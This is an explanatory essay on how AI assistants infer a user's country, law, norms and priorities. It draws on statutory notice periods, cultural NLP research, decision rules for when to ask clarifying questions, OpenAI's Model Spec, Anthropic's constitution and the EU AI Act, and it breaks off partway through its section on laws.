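# How AI systems read user priorities and cultural, ethical and legal context

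## What it takes to read a request in context

People around the world ask AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude everyday questions, many of which have no single right answer. For example, how much notice an employer must give depends on where the employee works, and whether a dinner guest should finish everything on the plate depends on who is hosting. Such requests are underspecified because the right answer depends on something the user has not said. To answer well, a system has to work out the user's context, meaning the facts about the user's place, law, community and aims that determine which answer fits. A system that answers for a different context has misread the request, even if every statement in its answer is true.

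Researchers study much of this problem as cultural NLP (natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language). In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) sorted over 375 papers in the field, more than half of them from 2025, by the ability each tries to measure or improve. The nine abilities they identified include translation, knowledge of customs and the prediction of survey answers. None is specifically about working out whose law applies or what a particular user wants, though an ordinary request can depend on both.

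### Where a model's defaults come from

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns in two main stages. First, developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more likely. Then people rate or compare its answers, and further training shifts it towards the kind of answer they preferred. Either stage can leave the model with a default, the context it applies when the user supplies none.

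The problem in the first stage is that there is much more text about some cultures than others. If most of the text about dismissal describes American workplaces, the likeliest answer to a question about dismissal that names no country is an American one. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes the text that models learn from as culturally imbalanced, and the resulting models as often leaning towards Western or English-speaking assumptions.

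Human feedback could correct the lean, but only if the raters notice it. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* that a pool of similar raters may call an answer fluent simply because it meets the dominant culture's expectations. Raters also judge many things at once. Yao and colleagues examined conversations about values and controversial subjects from PRISM, a collection of rated exchanges between people and models. They used a language model to sort the reasons users gave for preferring one answer to another. Agreement with the user's values came up in 11.4% of the comments, and helpfulness in 55.7%. People do not always write down their real reasons, so the first figure may be an underestimate. Still, a model that learns from such choices learns much more about what sounds helpful than about whose values an answer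 should reflect.

### Four things a system can misread

A user's priority is what they care about most in a request, even if they don't say so. For example, suppose someone who walks with a stick asks for the best train to a hospital appointment. The fastest route has two changes, but they would gladly travel half an hour longer to avoid changing trains. A model that recommends the fastest route has misread their priority, even if its train times are correct.

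Values are more general. They are standards of what is good or important, such as loyalty or care. Suppose a user asks whether to take a better-paid job abroad while both parents are growing frail. If a model compares salaries and rents but never mentions the parents, its answer puts independence first, while the user may put duty first. A model can also reach the right conclusion without reading the user's values correctly. Yao and colleagues, who questioned over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, describe two participants who both wanted media companies to be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about whether the information was accurate and verifiable, while the one from China cared about public safety and social order. The two would probably disagree about a report that was true but alarming.

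Local norms are a community's shared expectations about behaviour, and they are often unwritten. Dev and colleagues give the example of leaving food on the plate after dinner, which in China signals that the host provided plenty but in the United States or Japan may suggest waste or dislike.

A legal rule is an expectation that an authority has set and can enforce, but only within its own jurisdiction, the country or region where its law applies. Suppose an American worker asks whether the boss may change next week's shifts without warning. The US Department of Labor's *Wages, Pay and Benefits* guidance says that the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on pay and hours, allows this for adults unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. That answer doesn't apply to a worker in Lyon, who is covered by French law.

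A statute or a court can settle a disagreement about what the law requires. For a disagreement about a norm or a widely held value, one has to ask members of the community, who may not agree among themselves. Only the user can say what the user's priority is. Yao and colleagues built this last point into their questionnaire by having participants answer once for what their community expects and once for what they personally think is right. The two sets of answers were similar but not identical, so a model could know a community's expectations perfectly and still give one of its members the wrong advice.

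### Four steps from question to answer

To read a request correctly, an AI system has to notice that the answer depends on context, infer the context from cues, recall what applies there, and use it in the answer. Dev and colleagues at Google Research propose much the same sequence as a basis for building tests. They call noticing "cultural sensing" and inferring "cultural scoping", and they treat recall and use as parts of "cultural fluency".

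A user might type only "How much notice must my employer give me?" The answer depends on where the user works, whereas the chemical symbol for gold is the same everywhere, yet a question about either looks equally simple. A model that treats the two questions alike replies with a single figure.

The minimum notice an employer must give varies widely between countries. The UK government's *Redundancy* guidance gives a legal minimum of one week for people employed between a month and two years, then a week for each year of service, up to 12 weeks. *Dismissal or redundancy*, from the workplace advisory body Acas, gives the same scale for dismissals in general. For Germany, the EU agency Eurofound lists minimums that start at four weeks and reach seven months after 20 years. In Australia, the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Ending employment* guidance sets out a scale from one to four weeks, with an extra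 week for employees over 45 who have served at least two years. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act requires no notice, but another federal law, the WARN Act, requires it before some layoffs, and states may have their own rules.

| Length of service | UK | Germany | Australia | US, Fair Labor Standards Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1 week | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | none |
| 6 years | 6 weeks | 2 months | 4 weeks (5 if over 45) | none |
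| 20 years | 12 weeks | 7 months | 4 weeks (5 if over 45) | none |

After 18 months of service, an Australian employee is entitled to twice the minimum notice of a British one, but by six years the British employee is entitled to more. To work out a user's minimum notice, a model therefore needs their country, their length of service and, in Australia, their age.

A model has to infer the missing facts from cues. Dev and colleagues distinguish explicit cues, such as "in Tokyo", from implicit ones, such as the language of the request, the name of a dish or the word "flat" for a home. Earlier messages, a user profile or the location of the internet connection can supply more. Suppose the user with the notice question adds "they're making me redundant after six years". The word "redundant" suggests the user is not in the United States, where the Department of Labor writes of workers "terminated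 or laid off". The user may be in the UK, but could also be in Australia, where the regulator offers a "Notice and Redundancy Calculator". A salary in pounds would make the UK much more likely.

Cues can also conflict, as when somebody on an American internet connection writes "flat" for an apartment. A model may fail here even if it can state that notice rules differ between countries. It overlooks the word "redundant" and the amounts in pounds, and answers, accurately, that US federal law sets no general minimum notice period. As a result, a user who is entitled to six weeks' notice believes they are entitled to none.

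Recall can also fail on its own. The model could correctly infer that the user is in the UK, but then use the Australian scale and answer four weeks. This is an ordinary factual error, and anyone who checks the answer against the official guidance will catch it.

A model that knows the right rule can still fail to apply it. It might state the British scale correctly and then, asked to draft a reply to the employer, write a letter that accepts four weeks. It might overlook the contract, which can provide more than the legal minimum but never less, or Acas's condition that the person must legally be an employee. The user's priority also matters. UK employers can sometimes end a job at once and pay the wages for the notice period instead (payment in lieu of notice). That could suit a user with a new job waiting much better than one who wants to job-hunt while still employed.

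If the question comes with no cues, the model can ask for context, answer on a stated assumption ("if you work in the UK..."), or cover several cases. Dev and colleagues want a model to acknowledge the ambiguity and avoid defaulting to a Western answer. In their examples, a question about whether chips come hot or cold gets both the American and the British answer, while a question about how to disagree with one's boss gets a request for context. They also call for a way to judge how confident the model should be in its guess about the user, though they don't specify how confident is enough. A follow-up question about chips would only be a nuisance, but the case for asking is strong when the question is about notice periods, since two short questions, where the user works and for how long, remove most of the uncertainty.

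A model can take a norm into account without recommending that the user follow it. For example, a user who wants to refuse a family expectation still needs a model that understands that expectation. Dev and colleagues warn that a test which rewards strict adherence to dominant norms could reinforce an oppressive status quo, because communities dispute and change their norms.

### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

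The country is close to the right unit for questions of law, although it can be too large, as in the United States, where laws differ between states. Researchers use it for norms and values because it is convenient. They cannot observe a culture directly, so they substitute something easier to record. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed 90 papers, of which 37 used a geographical region as the substitute, 35 used language, and 17 used both.

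Every request is in some language, but language is a weak cue to context. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. The three face different clinical norms and have different resources available.

Survey data on people's values already exists for many countries. The World Values Survey, an academic project that began in 1981, gives a standardized questionnaire to representative national samples and has covered almost 120 societies. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that over 450,000 people have answered its questions on subjects such as trust, democracy, immigration and gender equality. The survey's eighth round began in January 2024,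 according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page.

A national average can hide a great deal of variation within a country. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. They criticised six for taking nationality as the main frame, which they argue obscures ethnic, linguistic and religious differences and overlooks diasporas. Some benchmarks are even coarser. One puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Six benchmarks also treat the majority's judgment as the correct answer, so a model that gives a minority's view loses marks even when that view is common. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the national category as one layer among several, because they consider it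 useful for regulatory needs, among other things.

Relying on nationality to decide what advice someone needs is a hard habit to break. In Dev and colleagues' ideal reply to a question about disagreeing with one's boss, the model asks for context and then advises directness "if Dutch" and an indirect approach "if Japanese". But many Dutch employees have a boss who takes open disagreement badly, and for them nationality is the wrong thing to ask about.

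The amount of variation found within a country depends partly on how it is measured. Using a standard questionnaire about personal values, Yao and colleagues found differences of 0.306 on their scale between demographic groups within a culture, and 0.354 between cultures. The second figure may be lower because three of their four communities, the Chinese, Japanese and South Korean, share a Confucian heritage. A comparison of Japan with Brazil might well show a larger difference. But even in this sample, a model given only a user's country would miss differences between demographic groups that are nearly as large as those between cultures.

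The method is hardest to apply to migrants and people with two cultures, because different parts of their context point to different places. If a nurse from Manila loses her job in Munich, German law governs her notice period. But the best wording for a letter telling her parents may depend on what people expect in the Philippines, or on what her own family has come to expect after her ten years abroad. An AI system can't infer either from her Munich address.

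## Why a misreading is a different failure from a false statement

The need to address misreading separately is less obvious than the need to avoid false statements, but there are four reasons to do so, each with exceptions. An answer can consist entirely of true sentences and still be wrong for the person who asked. Checking its facts will not reveal the problem. The people who most need the answer are the least able to notice the mistake. Finally, a shared default fails the same people every time.

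### True sentences, wrong answer

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a magazine report about accountants who had to correct AI-generated tax guidance because it applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. Such guidance could describe the US rules accurately and still lead a Canadian to file an incorrect return. Wang and Suresh call cases like this "not merely factual inaccuracies".

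*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2022), uses a standard classification of what people do with words to explain why truth is not enough. An assertive, such as "it's raining", describes the world and is true or false. A directive, such as an order or advice, tries to get the listener to do something. It is good if the action would achieve its purpose and the purpose fits what the listener wants or needs. Promises, expressions of feeling and formal declarations have their own tests, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel doubt that any single test could cover everything a chatbot says. A chatbot's advice usually mixes assertives with directives. "The 9.10 is the fastest train" may be true, while "take the 9.10" is bad advice for a passenger with a walking stick.

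Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation follow certain maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires, say only what you have reason to believe, be relevant and be clear. An answer that misreads the question can follow the maxim about truth but break the one about relevance. What counts as relevant depends on the common ground, the information both sides take for granted. A worker who asks a colleague how much notice their employer must give doesn't name the country, because both of them know it. The worker may also leave it out when asking a chatbot, which lacks that information. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their analysis comes from English-speaking linguistics and philosophy, and they leave open how other languages and cultures would interpret these norms. That gap matters here because people may differ over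 how much explanation is enough or how plainly to put it.

Whether a misreading contains a false sentence also depends on the wording. If an AI system assumes that a user who works in Leeds is employed in the United States, "Your employer doesn't have to give you notice" is false, though "US federal law sets no general notice period" is still true. Misreadings often contain false sentences of the first kind, but the mistake is about the user, not the law.

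### Who can catch the mistake

A fact-checker compares each claim in an answer with a reliable source. The claim about US federal law would pass this check. To catch the misreading, the checker needs cues from the rest of the conversation. If there are none, only the user can tell that something is wrong.

Wang and Suresh argue that users typically have to detect a wrong-country answer themselves, and that multilingual users who know little about local institutions are especially vulnerable. Someone who has run a British personnel office for 20 years will quickly recognize American employment law, but someone who moved to Britain last spring may be asking because they don't know that employees there have a legal right to notice. This is plausible, but Wang and Suresh inferred it from the models' answers and did not study whether users notice the error. Even a newcomer may be suspicious of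 an amount in dollars or an agency they have never heard of.

Users can spot a misreading of their priorities more easily than a false statement. The passenger with the stick knows that changing trains is hard, and can see the two changes in the itinerary. But the passenger can't see an option that the model left out, such as a slower direct train.

### The same people every time

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot that gets 5% of its answers wrong. If the errors fall at random, 500 people get a wrong answer to their first question, and a mostly different 500 get a wrong answer to their second. After ten questions, about 4,000 people have had at least one wrong answer, but hardly anyone has had more than three.

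Now suppose that the chatbot's only fault is a default that suits 95% of its users. It still gets 5% of its answers wrong, so after 10,000 users have asked ten questions each, it has produced about 5,000 wrong answers. But 500 of those users have had ten wrong answers each, and the other 9,500 have had none. A developer who looks only at average accuracy can't tell the two chatbots apart.

A second opinion may not help those 500. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studies what happens when several decision-makers, such as employers screening job applications, rely on algorithms that reject the same people. It compares the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed independently, and warns against neglecting these people when overall accuracy looks good. If two chatbots each fail 5% of users independently, both will fail about 25 of the 10,000. If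 they share a default, both will fail all 500, and a user who gets the same answer twice may take the agreement as confirmation. Shared defaults are a realistic worry, since all seven models that Wang and Suresh tested leaned towards American rules in English and Chinese rules in Chinese.

In practice, the 500 can avoid the error by stating their country, and sometimes their own rule matches the default anyway. A consistent error is also easier to fix than a random one, because once a developer knows who the 500 are, a single change could help all of them.

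### What a correct reading would be

To judge that an answer is wrong for a user, we need some idea of what would have made it right. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. These can call for different responses even to a small request, such as writing a message that refuses a cousin's request for a loan.

| What the system follows | Meaning | What it might do about the loan |
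|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Write a refusal |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means by the instruction | Write a refusal that keeps the cousin's goodwill |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Suggest lending, because the user always has before |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Follow the choice the user would make after going through their own budget |
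| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Protect the savings that pay the rent |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Weigh what relatives owe each other |

Gabriel finds problems with each of the six. Following instructions literally can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Following intentions is better, but he thinks it may require understanding the culture, institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. In the loan example, the model would need information about how a refusal sounds in this family, because a blunt "I can't" might be kind in one family and insulting in another.

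Past behaviour is an unreliable guide to what a user wants because many aims can explain it. A user who lent money may have done so out of affection or to avoid a scene. People also adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has always had little may ask for little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats this warning and adds that preferences may also be underspecified, misinformed or harmful. Relying on informed preferences removes some of these errors, but someone has to decide how to correct the user's actual wishes. Following the user's interests would rule out helping people to harm themselves, but an act can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, as theft sometimes is. Gabriel favours principles that combine the user's direction with moral limits. He wants a fair process for choosing them because people reasonably disagree about values.

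An AI system can therefore write a letter that correctly reflects what the user intends but not what is good for them. For most everyday requests, it is sensible to aim for what the user intends. If that conflicts with the user's interests, the system has reason to mention the rent, but rarely to write a different letter.

Whether a refusal is good also depends on the setting. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that appropriate behaviour depends on the situation, on people's identities and roles, and on culture. For instance, a person may joke critically about their own father, but a listener who agrees too heartily gives offence. They borrow a story from the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha, a traveller stranded overnight in Dallas, who phones an old college friend there without hesitation.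 In Tokyo she would hesitate to phone a former exchange student she had known equally well, because she wouldn't know whether the call would be welcome or even polite. Martha realises that she doesn't know the local norm, but a model that defaults to American norms might overlook the difference and tell her to call.

Leibo and colleagues say that a chatbot has no information about its user beyond what the user tells it, and they blame this for the bland, corporate tone of many systems. The first claim is too strong for products that store a profile or detect a location, but users still have context that the system lacks. Leibo and colleagues would prefer many specialised systems that communities can customise. A user who opens an app called "Comedy Writing Assistant" has already accepted different norms from one who opens "Tech Support". An app's name can indicate the right tone, but it rarely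 shows which country's employment law applies, so the system has to infer that or ask.

### When to ask

Suppose a model has a best guess about the user's context and must choose between answering on that guess and asking first. Let p be its confidence in the guess, L the loss to the user if the guess is wrong, and c the cost of asking, in the user's time and patience. If the model answers at once, the guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, and the reply removes all doubt, the user bears only the cost c. The model should therefore ask when

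(1 − p) × L > c.

As an illustration, suppose that asking the user a question carries a loss of 1 unit, and a wrong answer about notice periods carries a loss of 10. If a model is 60% confident, its expected loss from answering is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it should ask. At 95% confidence the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it should answer. The switch comes at 90%. For a trivial matter, such as whether "chips" are hot or cold, the loss from a wrong answer might be 0.5. The expected loss at 60% confidence is then 0.2, and asking is never worthwhile, because even a certain mistake carries a smaller loss than the question.

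*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version for language models. The model assigns probabilities to the things a user might want and works out how good its best action would be if it acted now. For each question it could ask, it works out its best action after each possible reply and averages the results by how likely the replies are. The value of the question is the improvement over acting now. The model asks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it, or acts if none does. The simple rule is the special case where a right answer scores 0, a wrong one scores −L and the reply removes all doubt, which makes the improvement exactly (1 − p) × L.

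A common alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, whatever is at stake. Dong and colleagues compared the approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. One test mixed an animal guessing game, worth 1 point per success, with diagnosis, worth 10. When the penalty for asking a question was very small, their method scored 14.14 and the best fixed threshold scored 11.49. Across all the tests, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But every task had a recorded right answer or a fixed set of preferences, and the researchers chose the penalty for asking. The results are therefore better evidence about questions of law than about norms.

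The simple rule takes p as given, but a model that hasn't noticed that the answer depends on context will in effect treat p as 1 and never ask. The rule also treats every wrong guess as equally harmful, although a British employee who gets the Australian notice period is harmed less than one who gets the answer from US federal law. Some missing facts don't matter at all. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes Ask2Decide, a test that values a hidden fact by how much worse a decision could turn out without it. As controls, the test includes facts that don't change the best plan, so that an agent gains nothing by asking about everything.

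A reply also doesn't always remove the doubt. A newcomer may not understand the question, and Wang and Suresh warn that frequent requests for clarification can burden people who don't yet know the local terms. For them, both L and c may be high. If a model asks only after drafting ten pages for the wrong country, that work is wasted. The rule also leaves out the option of stating an assumption, which Wang and Suresh would accept and which takes the user only a few seconds to read.

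The rule's most serious omission is that it ignores who bears the losses it adds up. With 95% confidence, L = 10 and c = 1, asking all 10,000 users would create a total loss of 10,000 units, while the default creates a loss of 5,000, all of it borne by the 500 users it misreads. Under the rule, those 500 therefore get wrong answers every time. The system could fix this by asking each user once and remembering the reply. Each user would then lose 1 unit in total, compared with an expected loss of 0.5 units for each question the model answers by guessing, so asking is better for anyone with three or more such questions.

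### Is it only a factual error about the user?

A sceptic could argue that a misreading is a kind of factual error. An answer written for the wrong country rests on an unstated premise, such as "this user works in the United States". If the answer stated that premise, it would contain a false statement like any other.

For law and units of measurement, usually only one reading is correct once the model has the relevant facts. "Bake at 350 degrees" makes sense in Fahrenheit but would ruin the dish in Celsius, and the kitchen's location determines which reading is correct. Statutory notice is similarly settled by the facts the law depends on. The distinction between a misreading and a false statement still matters for fixing the error. Training a model on more employment law doesn't help a user whose country it has misidentified, because it will only describe the wrong country's law more accurately.

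The objection is weaker for norms. What most people in a community expect is a matter of fact, and a model can get it wrong. But suppose a model has correctly established that a user lives in Seoul, that her parents expect her home for a holiday, and that half her friends would go and half would not. There is no factual error to correct, yet these facts don't determine what the model should advise. Gabriel makes the general point that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do.

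The user in Seoul needs advice before the holiday, and her friends disagree now, even if they might agree once they knew more and reasoned better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a well-known proposal along these lines in 2004, that powerful AI should follow what humanity would want under such conditions. Leibo and colleagues reject it, arguing that societies contain deep disagreements that can't be reduced to misunderstanding, and that people live together by using laws, courts and customs to handle conflict. They don't prove that the disagreements would remain if everyone had perfect information.

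Some priorities are facts about a person, such as the passenger's wish to avoid changing trains, and a model that assumes otherwise is mistaken. In other cases the user hasn't decided yet. Someone who has just lost a job may have no view on whether to work through the notice period or accept payment in lieu until they see how each would affect their rent and job search. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a conversation can make people more aware of their own goals, and here a model can help by setting out the two options. If it chooses for the user, data about their past won't show whether the choice was right, because they hadn't made up their mind.

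## What developers' rules and laws require

A company with users in nearly every country has to decide how far its AI system should adapt to each place and each person. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published rules on this, and the European Union and China have passed relevant laws. These texts describe how AI systems are meant to behave and are not evidence of how they actually behave.

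### OpenAI's approach to localization

Localization means that a developer deliberately adapts a system to one country's language, law and customs. OpenAI's policy statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) says that few countries can build a leading AI model themselves. According to the company, governments want "sovereign AI" they can help build, not just a translated product. OpenAI therefore wants to adapt one global model to different countries. It is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods.

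OpenAI says that in every deployment, it will not allow its models to enable violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life. For ChatGPT and other products it offers directly to consumers, it also promises that people should have easy access to information critical to their safety. In these products, localization may change an answer's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing and why. The model must also identify anything it has added.

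Tone and balance are hard to separate, even in a school. A history curriculum determines which events students learn about and how much time each one gets. If ChatGPT follows the Estonian curriculum on the Soviet period, it will stress some facts and leave out others, as any textbook does. OpenAI doesn't explain when following a curriculum would count as changing the balance of facts.

### The exception for local law

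The statement summarises rules from the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave. The October 27, 2025 edition sorts the rules into five levels, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones.

| Level | Who can override the rule | A rule that bears on local differences |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in a conversation | Don't produce hateful content about protected groups |
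| System | OpenAI, for example through a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user writes) | Comply with applicable local law |
| Developer | A company building on OpenAI's models | Give legal information, but not definitive legal advice |
| User | The user or the developer, by saying so | Present facts from an objective point of view |
| Guideline | The user or the developer, even implicitly | Treat no topic as off limits |

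OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 and August 2026 updates dealt largely with teenagers, and neither entry mentions localization or local law. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on October 29, 2026, with new guidance on human intent, memory and personalization. So the rules on reading a user's wishes are more likely to have changed than those on local law.

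In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI promises that localization in its consumer products will never override any rule above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement promises that localization won't change the facts, but it omits this exception. The exception matters because the rule about presenting facts objectively is at the user level, two levels below the rule about obeying local law. A government might therefore be able to change the balance of facts by passing a law, though not by saying that its citizens would prefer a different balance.

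Under this exception, compliance must still be consistent with OpenAI's worldwide commitments, such as those on persecution and surveillance. Even where the law requires changes, the model must avoid undermining people's ability to form informed opinions. Where necessary, it will still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse a request.

Avoiding a topic may be easier to justify than changing the facts about it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. A good answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and adds that China censors discussion of them. The model breaks the rules if it declines to answer, or if it describes the square as a landmark and leaves out the massacre. OpenAI's reason is that refusing to discuss a polarizing event implicitly endorses the status quo. But the rule that no topic is off limits is a guideline, and guidelines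 are the only level of rule that localization may override without a law requiring it. The user-level rules against misleading people and leaving out important viewpoints would still apply, so a localized model would have more room to decline the question than to describe the square as a landmark and omit the massacre.

The promises for consumer products also don't bind other companies that build on OpenAI's models or administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI only encourages them to follow the same principles. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's offering for educational institutions. If ChatGPT Edu counts as an organization's subscription, the Spec's promises about localization may be only recommendations for the pilot.

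A reported plan for the United Arab Emirates would test the policy much harder than a school curriculum would. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), which relays a report by the news outlet Semafor, OpenAI is developing a version of ChatGPT with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. This version would use the local Arabic dialect and restrict content to fit Emirati law and values. One person involved said a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI would keep offering the standard ChatGPT in the country and notify users when a request ran into legal limits.

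The claim about the political line comes from one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI has agreed to. If it is accurate, the plan is hard to reconcile with the promise about the balance of facts. OpenAI might treat G42 as an outside developer, and the Spec lets developers give a model a viewpoint, such as having it answer as an opponent of affirmative action. But the Spec also says outside customization must not introduce biases or omissions where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself. OpenAI has a financial reason to be accommodating, since eWeek also reports that MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in 2025.

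### How the Model Spec handles missing context

In most requests, the problem is that the user has left something out, not that there is a conflict with a government. OpenAI wants the model to weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question, which is the trade-off in the rule (1 − p) × L > c. The model should first look for the missing fact in the conversation or a trusted source, and ask only if it is still uncertain. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should attempt an answer and say what information would improve it.

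For example, if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. Asking first whether the user means New York or Minnesota is a violation. If a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team they mean, because well-known teams in American baseball, American football and Japanese baseball are called the Giants. It may guess only if it has a cue, such as a stored note that the user supports the San Francisco team.

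By the same reasoning, the model should ask for the country if a question about notice periods doesn't give one. But the Spec reserves clarifying questions for conversations with people. If a company's payroll software sends the model the same question and expects only a number, the model should return a number even if the request is somewhat ambiguous, so the company has to make sure its software supplies the country.

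Under the Spec, the model should also assume that a user's goals are similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being" unless there are signs to the contrary. This avoids pointless questions, since nearly everyone who asks for a train to the airport wants to arrive before the flight leaves. The assumption is less useful when reasonable people want different things, such as when a user is deciding whether to leave frail parents for a job abroad.

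OpenAI wants the model to use cultural cues when they change what a question means. In one example, a user who has said they are in the United States asks whether Black lives matter, and then whether all lives matter. The model should say yes to both, and explain that people who reject the premise of the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase "all lives matter". If someone asks in Korean whether all lives matter, without that context, the model should simply say yes. It is reasonable to guess that this user doesn't need the explanation, though a Korean speaker in Los Angeles might want it.

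Other cues lead only to stereotypes. When a user in traditional dress asks for dinner recipes on a video call, the model should ask which cuisines they like. Suggesting dishes from the culture their clothes suggest is a violation.

On moral questions, the model should usually describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. OpenAI illustrates what it means by respect with a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value these councils and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. An answer fails if it says that modern courts should probably replace the councils.

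For individual priorities, OpenAI gives the example of a user who is fed up with their job and wants help with a resignation letter. The user has previously said that saving for a home and having a stable income are top priorities. OpenAI says the model should mention this before drafting anything, and it treats writing the letter straight away as a violation. This is a stronger intervention than adding a note about savings beneath the finished letter. It could prevent an expensive mistake, but it would annoy someone whose priorities have since changed. OpenAI says the decision is the user's once they understand the concern.

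### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from its models. The document relies more on the model's judgment than on ranked rules. When Claude helps someone, Anthropic wants it to consider the person's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing, as well as the unstated standards a good answer should meet.

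Suppose an employee in Leeds asks for a letter accepting their job's end date. The immediate desire is the letter. The final goal may be to leave on good terms with all the pay they are owed, so Claude has reason to mention that the date is two weeks earlier than the law allows. The unstated standards probably include British spelling and the usual formality of such letters. Respect for autonomy means letting the employee accept the early date anyway. Concern for wellbeing might lead Claude to respond to signs that they are distressed about losing the job.

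Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. These instructions cover a user's unstated priorities better than a rule about countries could, but they don't specify how confident Claude should be before acting on a guess.

The constitution also deals with differences between moral traditions. Anthropic wants Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of making the world less diverse. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic wants it to emphasise the strands that favour cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. This emphasis is itself a moral position, and someone who believes that a religious duty allows no compromise would not accept it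 as neutral.

Some rules apply whoever the user is. Claude must never help make weapons that could cause mass casualties, for instance, and Anthropic's honesty standard for it rules out even white lies. A company that builds a product on Claude may restrict what it discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Anthropic lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh, alongside privacy and access to information. Claude therefore has more freedom than OpenAI's models to respond to the details of a case, but users will find it harder to predict what Claude will do when a local law conflicts with another value.

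### How closely models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured for the company how well they follow it. With the help of AI models, they wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was at least 6. GPT-4o, an older model, passed 72% of the tests. GPT-5 Thinking passed 89%, the highest share, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%.

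These results provide little evidence about localization. The Spec has no main section on the subject, so the section scores don't isolate it, and a separate score would be unreliable with fewer than three conversations per point. The tests also use simple everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they did not weight the tests by importance or by how often such requests occur. Another weakness is that the model with the highest score also did the grading.

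### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses local differences through rules on data. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and assessing credit. Under Article 10(4), the data for such a system must take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends people to use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 42(1) presumes that a system meets this requirement if it has been trained and tested on data that reflect that setting.

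Suppose a company uses American CVs to train a program that ranks job applicants, then sells it to employers in Poland. The program may undervalue Polish vocational qualifications because they rarely appeared in its training data. To benefit from the presumption, the company would have to train and test the program on data that reflect Polish job applications. The data that satisfy this EU-wide duty vary from place to place.

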